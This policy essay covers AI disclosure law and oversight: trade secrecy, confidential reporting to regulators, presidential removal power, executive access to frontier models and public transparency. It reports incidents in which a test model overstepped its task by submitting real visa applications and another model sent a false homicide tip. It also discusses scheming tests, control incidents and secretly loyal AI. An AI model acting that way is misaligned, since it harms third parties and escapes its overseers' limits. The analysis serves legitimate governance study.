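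If a federal agency promised to keep private how many internal users a developer has, a journalist's FOIA request for that number would therefore very likely fail, even if the number was worthless to competitors. The Court left open whether such a promise is necessary. An agency that wants to be able to release the information later might be wise not to make one.

Morten is more interested in what an agency may choose to publish than in what FOIA lets it withhold. He argues that agencies can usually publish trade secrets legally, though doing so may require some preparation and sometimes compensation for the owner. Many officials and scholars believe that the law forbids agencies to reveal trade secrets, and the GAO stated in 2020 that federal laws generally do. The Trade Secrets Act of 1948 makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal them without legal authority, but Morten argues that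 most major regulators, including the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), have authority to reveal at least some of them under the statutes that empower them.

One of his examples is Theranos, which claimed to have invented a better blood-testing device. After federal inspectors found serious problems in its laboratory, Theranos tried to keep their report confidential by invoking trade secrecy. The agency published the report in 2016, including details of technical flaws in the device. Outside experts concluded from it that the device was unreliable, and Theranos soon voided or corrected tens of thousands of test results.

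Morten proposes "bounded gardens", in which an agency lets selected people see secret information under conditions that prevent them from using it commercially. He does not want agencies to publish every secret they hold. For AI, this might mean letting university researchers read a developer's internal risk assessments after they sign an agreement. This could work well for risks that companies create, but if the government were suspected of misusing AI, a government agency would be choosing who could read the evidence.

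His argument is also weaker for AI than for drugs or aircraft. The Federal Trade Commission has unmatched powers to gather information from companies, but Congress has barred it from disclosing trade secrets. In the main precedent for compulsory disclosure, Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court allowed the EPA to demand a pesticide's health and safety data in exchange for permission to sell it. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski likewise argues that governments can make disclosure a condition of taking part in a market when the information helps to explain a product. A developer that uses a model only internally is not asking for permission to sell it, so a court might find that the precedent does not apply.

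The Monsanto case also shows why lawmakers should be careful about promising confidentiality. The Court held that if the law guaranteed confidentiality when a company submitted its data, disclosing the data later could amount to taking the company's property, for which the government would have to pay. A guarantee made today may therefore make it expensive for a future legislature to allow disclosure.

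Elon Musk's company xAI has made a similar property claim in its challenge to a California law that requires generative AI developers to disclose information about their training data. xAI argued in its lawsuit that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal court denied xAI's request to block enforcement of the law, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had by then published summaries of their training data to comply, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The court's decision was preliminary, and a summary can be vague enough to reveal little. Still, trade secrecy has so far been a weaker defence against publication than xAI hoped.

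### What a regulator would do with the information

Stix and colleagues describe in some detail how a government agency might learn about a developer's internal systems. They propose that a team of the company's own staff test each new system before anyone uses it internally. The team would look especially for scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. The team would report the results to an oversight board, which would decide whether the company could use the system and, if so, who could use it and for what. The board could also review usage daily and audit who had access.

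The company could appoint independent experts to this board. Stix and colleagues admit that this may not be enough if somebody can disband or overrule the board, and give OpenAI's former board as an example. Once systems became powerful enough to worry national security officials, the board could instead consist of people from selected government agencies.

If the board stayed outside government, it could still send an agency detailed reports. These would cover each system's capabilities, its results in tests for dangerous capabilities, who was allowed to use it, and the company's emergency plans. In high-stakes cases, the agency could veto some of the company's decisions. The public might learn the company's general safety practices and who sat on the board.

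A regulator would need to know in detail what an AI system can do before it could sensibly veto the system's use. It would also need to know how thieves might use a model in order to plan for its theft. Some of this information, such as which safeguards have failed and not been fixed, should stay confidential. The case for reporting to a regulator is strongest for loss of control and theft, because a government can act in ways that readers of a public report cannot, such as by defending a data centre against foreign spies.

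A regulator's need for information is not in itself a reason to keep it from others. Suppose a developer has lifted its usual restrictions for one customer. The regulator should know this, and so should anyone else who might object. The regulator can still act on the information if the public has it too.

Stix and colleagues suggest that companies might voluntarily share information with governments in exchange for benefits such as physical protection for data centres, faster permits and a secure energy supply. Such a deal could get reporting started before any new law passed, but it would also make the developer dependent on the government. A company that relied on the deal for electricity would have reason to hesitate before reporting that officials were misusing its model, and officials who wanted to keep the model might overlook the company's failings.

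### Do people say more in confidence?

The best evidence that confidentiality encourages people to report problems comes from aviation. In late 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport. The pilots told their company, but it had no system for warning other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board (NASA, 2021).

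The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in its first six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The pilots' union told the FAA that a reporting system could work only if somebody else received the reports. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA came to agree that its enforcement role would discourage people from reporting, and asked the space agency NASA to run the system instead.

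The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it works. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a report. Two analysts read it within five working days and decide how urgent it is, and an analyst may phone the sender with questions. NASA then removes everything that could identify the sender, returns the part of the form with their name on it as proof that they reported, and destroys the original report.

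A regulation quoted in NASA (2016) prohibits the FAA from using these reports to punish anyone, except when they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it may still record a violation but will waive the fine or suspension. To qualify for the waiver, the person must have broken the rule unintentionally, had no violations in the previous five years, and reported the mistake within ten days.

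The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and about 8,800 a month in 2023. By the end of that year, NASA had received more than two million reports and sent 7,436 safety alerts. Many of the alerts are about mundane problems. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge an X painted on a stretch of pavement so that pilots would not think the pavement was in use. NASA cannot order fixes, so it depends on airports, airlines and the FAA to make them.

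The contrast with the FAA's own programme is striking, but it is hard to know how much of it is due to the change of recipient. An FAA official had also pushed for much stronger protection from punishment, which may have mattered just as much.

Aviation is an odd precedent for disclosure only to a regulator. Pilots stayed silent when their reports went to the regulator. NASA now receives the reports, keeps the pilots' names secret, and puts many of the reports, with identifying details removed, in a database that anyone can search. NASA is part of the executive branch, so the system's success suggests that people will confide in a body that answers to the President if it cannot punish them, but it is little evidence of what happens when the President is the suspect.

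The design might suit employees of AI companies better than the companies themselves, because readers could often guess which company an anonymous report came from, as with Cal OES's annual reports. The protection from punishment is also limited to accidental violations, but the office in the invented case is ranking its opponents on purpose.

Regulators do not have to rely on goodwill because, as Morten points out, most can demand documents, send inspectors and penalise companies that refuse, and some can keep a product off the market until they have the data they want. Fears that companies will stop cooperating if their information is disclosed may also be exaggerated. The Department of Agriculture had long promised shops that it would keep their food-stamp figures private, but the appeals court in the Argus Leader case found no meaningful evidence that shops would leave the food-stamp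 programme if the figures came out.

Confidentiality also does not guarantee honesty. In 1941, FDA inspectors found widespread and deadly contamination in an antibiotic that Winthrop Chemical made. Winthrop falsely told the FDA that the problem was limited to one lot of tablets. The FDA then publicised details of the company's manufacturing process, including that machines for two different drugs stood side by side in one room. In the scandal that followed, Winthrop reformed the process and replaced many of its executives.

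Regulators find it much harder to compel answers to questions they have not thought to ask. METR had this problem in 2026 with its Frontier Risk Report, which assessed the risk that AI companies could lose control of their own systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part voluntarily. A METR researcher who worked on the report, and who favours far more openness, later said that each question needed an obvious connection to the risk that a model might pursue the wrong goals. This ruled out open-ended requests, such as asking a company to describe its training process in detail. The researcher also said that lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. A friend of the researcher compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

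The companies could also redact whatever they had shared. For months, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. During one exercise, a single METR employee spent three weeks testing a company's defences from the inside and had to avoid revealing anything about it in meetings with his own manager. When the group could talk to more of its peers, they raised many considerations that the group had missed.

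This story supports both sides. METR had no power to compel the companies, which might have refused to take part without the right to redact. They knew that METR planned to publish a report, which may be why their lawyers were so careful, and a regulator that promised confidentiality might have received franker answers. But that regulator would have had to do without the outside experts, who contributed a lot once they were allowed to see the evidence. METR's staff had to wait months to discuss the evidence with them, and SB 53's need-to-know rule for internal-use summaries does not provide for such a discussion.

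## The case against relying on the executive branch

Confidential reporting helps the public only if the regulator acts on what it learns, and that is much less certain when the official suspected of misusing AI can dismiss the regulator. In the hypothetical case, the head of the agency that receives the engineer's finding could suppress the report, exploit it, or use it against the engineer.

### What a captured agency can do with a report

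The easiest way for an agency to mishandle a report is to bury it. The agency head files it, opens no inquiry and tells nobody. He doesn't have to be corrupt to do this, since he may guess that the head of government would rather not hear about it. Outsiders can't tell a buried report from one that the agency investigated and found groundless, because both are kept confidential.

An agency can also exploit what it learns. Suppose a developer truthfully reports that an internal model can identify the author of an anonymous post from its style. The agency now knows about the capability months before journalists or opposition parties could take precautions, and it can suggest that the police ask for access. In this situation, confidential reporting may be worse than no reporting, because the government gets the idea from the report.

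A report can also reveal who made it. If only six engineers can read the usage logs, a detailed account of the office's queries narrows the search to six people. The agency could pass the report to the office, which could then have someone's security clearance revoked or start a leak investigation. The company could also face retaliation, particularly if it sells to the government. One well-known punishment might deter other engineers from looking for misuse.

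The executive may also help keep an AI project secret, as Kokotajlo argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He imagines a secret AGI project whose leaders care only about their own interests. If they told the President nothing, an employee might blow the whistle, and an alarmed White House might shut the project down. They would do better to brief him early, say that the technology is too dangerous for China to have, and ask for his help with security. The President would then be a "fellow conspirator", and if an employee later came forward, his first thought would be that the employee was a traitor.

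The White House could then help the project prevent leaks, and suppress or discredit any that occurred. Kokotajlo doubts that another part of the government could stop the project without the President's approval. The President would also have trouble noticing if he had been misled. He could not judge the developer's safety argument himself, and he would hesitate to consult many outside experts because each might leak.

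Kokotajlo is predicting how people would behave, and he gives no example of this happening with AI. Presidents fall out with companies, and one who suspected a developer of deceiving him might be glad to hear from a whistleblower. But even a well-meaning President would probably react as Kokotajlo predicts if he sincerely believed that secrecy was keeping a weapon out of China's hands. One reader of the essay replied that an honest briefing might end no better, because the President could take over the project and keep the power for himself.

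If a law made developers report only to the executive, officials would regularly learn about risks that the public had not heard of. If they ignored a risk and it later caused harm, an employee who revealed the report would embarrass the officials as well as the company. The agency could then have its own reasons for keeping the report secret.

### How independent US regulators are

Congress tried for more than a century to protect some regulators from presidential pressure by limiting the President's power to dismiss them. When it created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914, it allowed the President to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this limit in Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935), reasoning that the FTC's work was mainly judicial and legislative. Dozens of other agencies have similar rules.

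President Trump dismissed both Democratic FTC commissioners in March 2025, leaving two Republicans. He told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, challenged her dismissal in court, and the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in Trump v. Slaughter on June 29, 2026.

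Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so anyone who wields part of that power must answer to him. The President can ensure this only if he can dismiss them at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court counted issuing binding regulations, deciding cases within the agency and suing companies on behalf of the United States as executive work, and the FTC does all three. The only part of *Humphrey's Executor* that survives is the observation that Congress may protect an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power".

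If a federal AI regulator could write rules and fine developers, the president could therefore almost certainly fire its members at will, even if Congress gave it five members from both parties with long terms. A body that only received reports and passed them on might fall outside the ruling, because the Court tied executive power to what an agency does to private parties. That is far from certain, since the Court declined to define the limits of executive power. Such a body would also struggle to get answers from an unwilling developer.

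On the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In Trump v. Cook, it upheld the limits on dismissing the bank's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI regulator would lack. The five-to-four decision let Governor Lisa Cook keep her job while her case continued, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

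The Court also left open whether the President can directly dismiss officials whom agency heads appoint. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give the President direct control over virtually all federal employees. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, is more cautious but also thinks the ruling could affect job protections for civil servants. Those protections matter for disclosure because a civil servant is likely to be the first person in the agency to read a report.

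| Federal officials | Connection with AI disclosure | Can the President dismiss them? |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Commerce | Department contains the federal AI testing centre | Yes |
| Director of the NSA | Decides which models count as "covered" under a 2026 order | Yes |
| FTC commissioners | Can act against companies that deceive consumers | Yes, since Trump v. Slaughter |
| Inspectors general | Investigate abuses inside their own departments | Yes, though the law requires notice to Congress |
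| Staff whom agency heads appoint | Read and assess reports | Unsettled |
| Federal Reserve governors | None | Only for cause |

Roberts defended his ruling on democratic grounds, arguing that regulators whom the President can dismiss answer to him, and he answers to the voters. A regulator whom nobody can dismiss could also abuse its power, and voters would have no way to remove it. But voters can hold a President responsible only for what they know about, and they may know too little if the regulator receives its reports in confidence. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented, warned that the majority had turned the President's duty to execute the laws faithfully into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws".

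The President had already removed many of the people whose job is to watch the executive branch from inside. On January 24, 2025, he dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, and he gave neither. A federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful that September but did not reinstate the inspectors general, partly because the President could have given notice and dismissed them again. In January 2025, the President also removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews how counterterrorism programmes affect people's rights. This left one member, too few for a quorum.

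None of these dismissals was known to be connected to AI. But an inspector general at the Pentagon or a member of the privacy board would have been among the more obvious officials in the executive branch to investigate a case like the engineer's.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could still take powers back from agencies, or require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. A supermajority rule could give members of the minority party a veto, as long as the President had not dismissed them all. These voting rules are better at stopping an agency from acting than at making it act. If an AI commission needed four votes to open an investigation, a President who wanted to suppress a report could block the investigation by leaving two of the commission's five seats empty.

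Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed a different kind of regulator, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Companies would have a significant say over safety reviews, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. It would be harder for the President to dismiss the head of a private body than the head of an agency. But the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA, and the President can very likely dismiss the commissioners after Trump v. Slaughter. An AI regulator with a similar overseer would have the same weakness, and the industry's influence would make it a worse recipient for disclosures about suspected misconduct by a company.

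State regulators such as Cal OES are outside the ruling altogether.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

The invented case begins when a developer gives a government office early access to an unreleased model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, invites developers to do something similar. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments and agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing models with advanced hacking abilities. They must also maintain a classified process for measuring those abilities. The Director of the NSA then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are "covered frontier models".

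A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These partners, whom the government helps to choose, may get the model well before the public does. The government could therefore have it for much longer than a month before anyone outside this circle can try it, although many press accounts describe the period as 30 days before public release. An earlier draft of the executive order would have asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

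The agencies finished the framework on time. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported on August 3 that the government had classified the tests and the thresholds but not the framework, which it still declined to release. According to *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, from the Croatian news site tportal, a White House official told Axios that the framework being unclassified did not mean the administration would publish it. The White House briefed companies on August 4 but had not released the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner listed who had access to it among the open questions.

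Part of this secrecy is justified, because a foreign government that knew exactly how the NSA tested models could work out which attacks the United States can and can't detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts this reason for classifying the tests, but points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the GAO no role. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks it reasonable in principle for the government to review models before release, but objects to how it does so. She points out that American export controls have for decades relied on public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

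For anyone worried about political misuse, the rules on what officials may do with a model matter more than the test scores. The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on use and nondisclosure, and leaves the details to the framework. Those requirements may limit officials to testing, or they may let an agency use the model for something else, and people outside the process cannot find out which. A nondisclosure rule would probably be meant to protect the developer's secrets, but if it also covered what officials did with the model, it could stop an engineer from reporting those officials.

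The NSA is also an awkward choice of judge because it collects foreign intelligence, partly by breaking into computers, and so has a use for the abilities it is testing for. If Axios' sources are right, the agency was already using Mythos Preview in April. And the president can dismiss its director at any time, as Trump did to General Timothy Haugh in April 2025 without publicly explaining why.

The NSA also knows more about hacking than almost any other part of the government, and someone has to do this work. In April 2026, Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security holes in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware. The same order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate how such holes are found and fixes are distributed, and tells agencies to make security tools available to rural hospitals and community banks. The government cannot protect those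 organisations from a threat it has not heard about. The executive therefore has a strong claim to see the model early, but a much weaker claim to be the only body that knows the rules of access, because letting a congressional committee read those rules would not delay security fixes.

### Incident reports to the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which uses his preferred term for AI, on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The force soon had to deal with an incident that Anthropic disclosed. A model Anthropic was testing was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model submitted 20 incomplete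 visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

By October 9, the force had said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Within about a week, it assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, to design the reporting process. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

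The guidance is useful for handling what it calls a "control incident". Under it, developers should keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did and find the cause before restarting a system. It also sets up channels for reporting near-misses. A control incident is defined as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and, in doing so, gets around its operator's limits. In the invented case, the model did exactly what the office told it to, so the case falls outside this definition. The force's own demand seems broader and includes hacks and attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, but nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that it covers misuse by officials.

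Anyone who reported such misuse through these channels would be reporting to people who answer to the President. Michael's appointment makes the problem worse. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, and Michael, a Pentagon official, is now designing the process developers would use to report problems with their models. He may well design a good process, but a developer would need courage to use it to report suspected misuse by a Pentagon office.

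Hoefer also worries that companies may be less candid if their reports could be used against them. An honest report describes what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, and this could help a prosecutor as much as an engineer. NASA solved a similar problem for pilots by limiting how the FAA could use their reports. An AI developer reporting to the force would want to know whether other departments could use its report against it, especially if it were in a dispute with one of them.

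The visa applications also show why the executive needs to hear about some incidents quickly. Only the State Department could check its systems and make sure that nobody processed the forms. Anthropic told the government about the applications itself, but it was slower to report another incident, in which a model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police found out in early October. The police complained about the delay. A federal reporting rule might have shortened it, though the local police were the ones who most needed to know.

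### The federal testing centre

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November 8, 2026) cites two former government officials who say that staff at the government's AI testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had also stopped publishing its research. The White House did not respond to the news agency's specific questions.

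Formally, this changes little, because a centre inside the Commerce Department was never independent of the President. But a formal chain of command produces memos and gives several people the chance to object, while an informal request to soften a finding may leave no record for an inspector general or a court to find. The centre was not very independent of the industry either. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, noted in May that the centre tested models under voluntary agreements with the companies and described itself as their "primary point of contact" in government.

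Ending publication seems more serious than changing the reporting lines. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop issuing public reports of its assessments days after the President signed Executive Order 14409. In August, members of Congress began asking why. When the centre published its results, readers could compare them with the developer's claims and would notice if a promised report never appeared. Now the centre could withhold a finding without anyone outside knowing it existed.

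The sources were former officials describing an internal reporting arrangement, which is not especially sensitive information, yet they asked the Associated Press not to name them in case current staff suffered for it. If they were right to worry, an employee with evidence of political misuse would have much more to fear.

Defenders of the arrangement reasonably argue that being closer to the President could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It lost one director within days of hiring him in April and another a few months later, and the head of its parent institute has been running it in the meantime. An independent agency can achieve little if it is neglected, and a warning about a dangerous model is more useful if somebody at the White House reads it. But the centre could both brief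 the White House and publish its research. Britain's AI Security Institute is also part of a government department, and it regularly publishes its findings.

Staff shortages or a fear of revealing security holes might explain the silence. Nobody has shown that the centre suppressed a finding, that the NSA used its early access improperly, or that an official punished a developer for an incident report. The critics quoted in the Associated Press story worried at least as much that officials would go easy on the technology industry as that officials would abuse AI themselves.

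A lack of evidence does not prove a cover-up, even though such evidence would be hardest to see in confidential channels. The case against relying on the executive branch does not depend on that proof. Disclosure rules often outlast the administration that wrote them, and every future President will inherit the power to dismiss the people who receive the reports. Even someone who completely trusts the current President has to decide whether to trust the next one with the same arrangement.

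### When the company is the abuser

If a developer's chief executive were building secretly loyal AI systems, the executive branch would be the most obvious body to stop him. It has investigators and prosecutors, and it can act within hours. Legislative committees can hold hearings and newspapers can publish stories, but neither can seize a data centre.

The government used some of this power in June 2026. Less than two weeks after the President signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from sharing its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with foreign nationals, saying that users might be able to get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic disabled access to both models and made changes that met the department's objections, according to The Straits Times. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to De Mooy. No other body discussed here could have forced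 changes to a deployed model so quickly.

But the government acted this quickly by using a law written for another purpose. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary". Amazon had apparently reported a way around the safeguards, and the department acted without a formal testing process or agreed thresholds. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk earlier in the year. Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned after the June order that the government might use its role in choosing early partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

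The law does limit what the executive can do alone. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly block any attempt to impose it without a statute. But a company that has just seen a competitor lose 19 days of sales may still decide not to challenge the government in court. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

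Officials who can stop a dangerous company can therefore also frighten one that knows something embarrassing about the government. Taking that power away would leave the public exposed to rogue developers. Requiring officials to explain each use of it to someone they cannot fire would do much less harm. The Commerce Department could have sent Amazon's report and its own reasoning to a congressional committee on the day it acted, without delaying Anthropic's compliance.

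## What public disclosure adds, and how an executive can obstruct it

If the agency that should receive the engineer's finding is captured, the developer could publish the finding on its website instead. This works better than a confidential report only if the finding reaches people whom the executive branch doesn't control, and if they can understand it, check it and act on it. The executive must also be unable to prevent the publication or punish the publisher.

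Reaching people is the easy part of public disclosure. An opposition politician, a donor on the office's list or a reporter abroad can read a web page, and the head of government can't fire any of them.

### Common knowledge

Publication also affects people who already knew. Suppose a thousand officials have learned in separate confidential briefings that the office is ranking the government's opponents. Each would refuse to cooperate if at least 200 others refused too, because the government couldn't easily replace that many people. But each assumes that only a few dozen colleagues know, so she keeps quiet, and everyone else's silence seems to confirm her guess.

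Then a newspaper prints the story. The officials learn nothing new about the office, but each now knows that the others know, and that the others know she knows. Philosophers and economists call this common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An official who was waiting for 200 others to act now has some reason to expect that they will.

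A confidential report can't create common knowledge among officials unless they can talk to each other, no matter how many of them receive it. Putting a document online may not create it either. If a developer mentions "a government customer" on page 90 of a transparency report, an official who finds the line has no reason to think that her colleagues found it too. Common knowledge can also help the government. If every front page carries the story and nobody objects, each official learns that her colleagues will tolerate what the government is doing.

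The political scientists James Hollyer, Peter Rosendorff and James Vreeland have tested a version of this idea on whole countries. They estimated how readily 125 governments released credible economic data between 1980 and 2010. Their summary for GIJN, *What Makes Governments Resistant to Coups?*, reports that in autocracies, more disclosure was associated with more protests and more transitions to democracy. They think this is because people will risk protesting only if they are fairly sure many others are discontented too. They also suspect the effect is weaker when people get their news within narrow social or political groups.

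*Why do Autocrats Disclose?* (2018) estimates that a one-standard-deviation rise in transparency goes with a 38 to 61 percent higher hazard of democratisation (roughly, the chance of a transition at any given time). This is a correlation, and it concerns economic statistics in autocracies, so it's only indirect evidence about AI misuse in a democracy.

The 2018 paper also examines which autocrats disclose information. Leaders who fear rivals inside their own regime have a reason to, because a public that can organise might remove the plotters along with the leader. Entrenched and personalistic rulers have less to fear from rivals and are particularly unlikely to disclose. If the same is true of AI, the governments most worth watching will disclose the least voluntarily, so a duty to publish has to be in place before they take office.

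### Total research transparency

The most ambitious proposal for openness is in AI 2040, a plan published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads. In the plan's main scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's compliance. The group would prefer to run this agreement through "total research transparency", which would make nearly all research on the most capable models public almost immediately.

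AI companies would still own their data centres, but they would have to separate those that train new models from those that only run finished models for customers. US and Chinese auditors would monitor the training sites. Each site would have a sealed database containing the model weights, the internal signals a model produces as it runs, and some of the training data and settings. No human, inside or outside the company, could look at its contents directly.

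Everything else would go into an unsealed database, including code, prompts and the reasoning that AI systems write out as they work. Outsiders could request anything in it, and whatever left the site would also go into a public database. Members of the public could buy computing time at the site and run experiments on half-trained models, with the same access as the company's researchers.

To stop someone from smuggling out the weights, the plan caps outgoing data at about one megabyte per second and auctions the bandwidth. Sending a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days, even if nothing else used the connection, and the public database would contain a copy of everything sent.

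The AI Futures Project argues that this openness would help people tell a corrupt regulator from an honest one. Suppose officials stop a company's training run, saying it was dangerous, and the company says they are punishing it for its politics. If the evidence is confidential, voters can't tell who is right, and a judge may struggle to. Under total research transparency, judges, legislators and voters could ask any expert to examine the code and test results.

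The group wants openness mainly because it expects officials to regulate badly if the only experts they can consult work for the companies they are regulating. Its second reason is that openness would make abuses of power harder. The proposal would be especially useful against secret loyalties, because outsiders could search the records of each training step. The group therefore thinks a government could hide such a loyalty only if Washington and Beijing colluded.

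Openness would also reveal algorithms that covert projects could use. The group compares its proposal with two more closed ones and estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

| Arrangement | What leaves the training site | Estimated leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everything outside the sealed database | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved, finished models, and researchers going home | About 47% |
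| Algorithmic security | Finished models only, while researchers and auditors stay on site | About 14% |

The project calls these estimates very rough and admits that its members aren't security experts. If the estimates are about right, total openness leaks only 20 percentage points more than filtered transparency, because researchers who go home take ideas with them. Reducing leakage to 14% would require confining researchers and auditors to the site and cutting off their communications. How much the leaks would help rivals also depends on what their spies would learn anyway.

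The group accepts the leaks because it worries more about poor regulation than about covert projects. It would limit the damage mainly by ensuring that there are fewer new algorithms to leak, which requires the agreement between the United States and China. The proposal looks much worse without that agreement.

The group concedes other drawbacks. Companies might avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests for misbehaviour in their models, because they couldn't hide the results. Leading companies would dislike losing their advantage over competitors. Much of the US executive branch would probably object to giving rivals so much information. This objection seems especially serious if the aim is to expose abuses by the executive, because it would have to negotiate the agreement and help enforce it.

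Total research transparency also wouldn't clearly expose the office in the invented case, because the office is a customer and the plan mostly opens up research. The plan requires records of "high-risk" use, such as designing robots or doing research relevant to engineered pandemics, but ranking politicians for prosecution would count as lower risk. The developer would probably still have logs, since only users of older models could insist on leaving no record. Safety researchers might receive some of those logs, but the plan doesn't promise them to the public.

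### Checking what a company publishes

A company's published statement about its own model is only a claim until somebody else examines the evidence. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the government said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the methods "simple" and said that other public models had similar weaknesses. Anyone could read both claims, but readers couldn't tell which side was exaggerating without seeing the method, which there were good reasons not to publish.

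Statements about a released model are easier to check because researchers can test it themselves. For an unreleased model, the public has to rely on an outside evaluator such as METR, and on how much the developer let the evaluator see. "METR examined our logs and agrees" deserves considerably more trust than "we examined our logs", and a law that requires publication should make developers state whether an outside evaluator checked their claims.

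The engineer's finding would be easy to understand, since it is a list of names with a question about prosecuting them, but hard to check. The government could deny everything and accuse the developer of forging the logs, and publishing the logs in reply would expose the people on the list. An auditor who had read the logs could support the developer. A cryptographic commitment published before the dispute began would also help, by showing that the developer hadn't rewritten the logs since. By contrast, most readers wouldn't understand a new training method, but a rival laboratory could try to reproduce the results.

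### Acting on it

Publication has sometimes led to change fairly quickly. In June 2013, journalists used documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, to reveal that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Within two years a federal appeals court had ruled the programme unlawful and Congress had voted to end it. But these changes depended on judges whom the government obeyed and legislators who worried about voters.

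Information alone doesn't stop someone who commands the police and the army. A president who is ready to ignore the courts and cancel an election can survive a damaging news story if enough people keep following orders. *Why do Autocrats Disclose?* points out that small protests against autocrats usually fail and that the protesters suffer considerably. If obedient AI systems had already replaced many of the officials and soldiers who might refuse, fewer people would be left to act together once the abuse was common knowledge. Publication is therefore most useful early, while the abuse still needs many people's help and voters can still remove whoever is responsible.

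### Legal tools for silencing a discloser

The US government finds it hard to stop a newspaper from publishing something. In 1971, the Supreme Court let The New York Times and The Washington Post continue printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. A newspaper's source has much less protection. The government prosecuted Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the papers, until a judge dismissed the case because of government misconduct. It has also charged Snowden under the Espionage Act.

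An executive that wanted to silence the engineer would probably start with classification. Officials can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release could damage national security. This power usually doesn't cover a developer's own test results, but it could cover the questions a government office types into a model. If the office worked on a classified network, an engineer would need a security clearance to see the logs and would have promised in writing to keep them secret.

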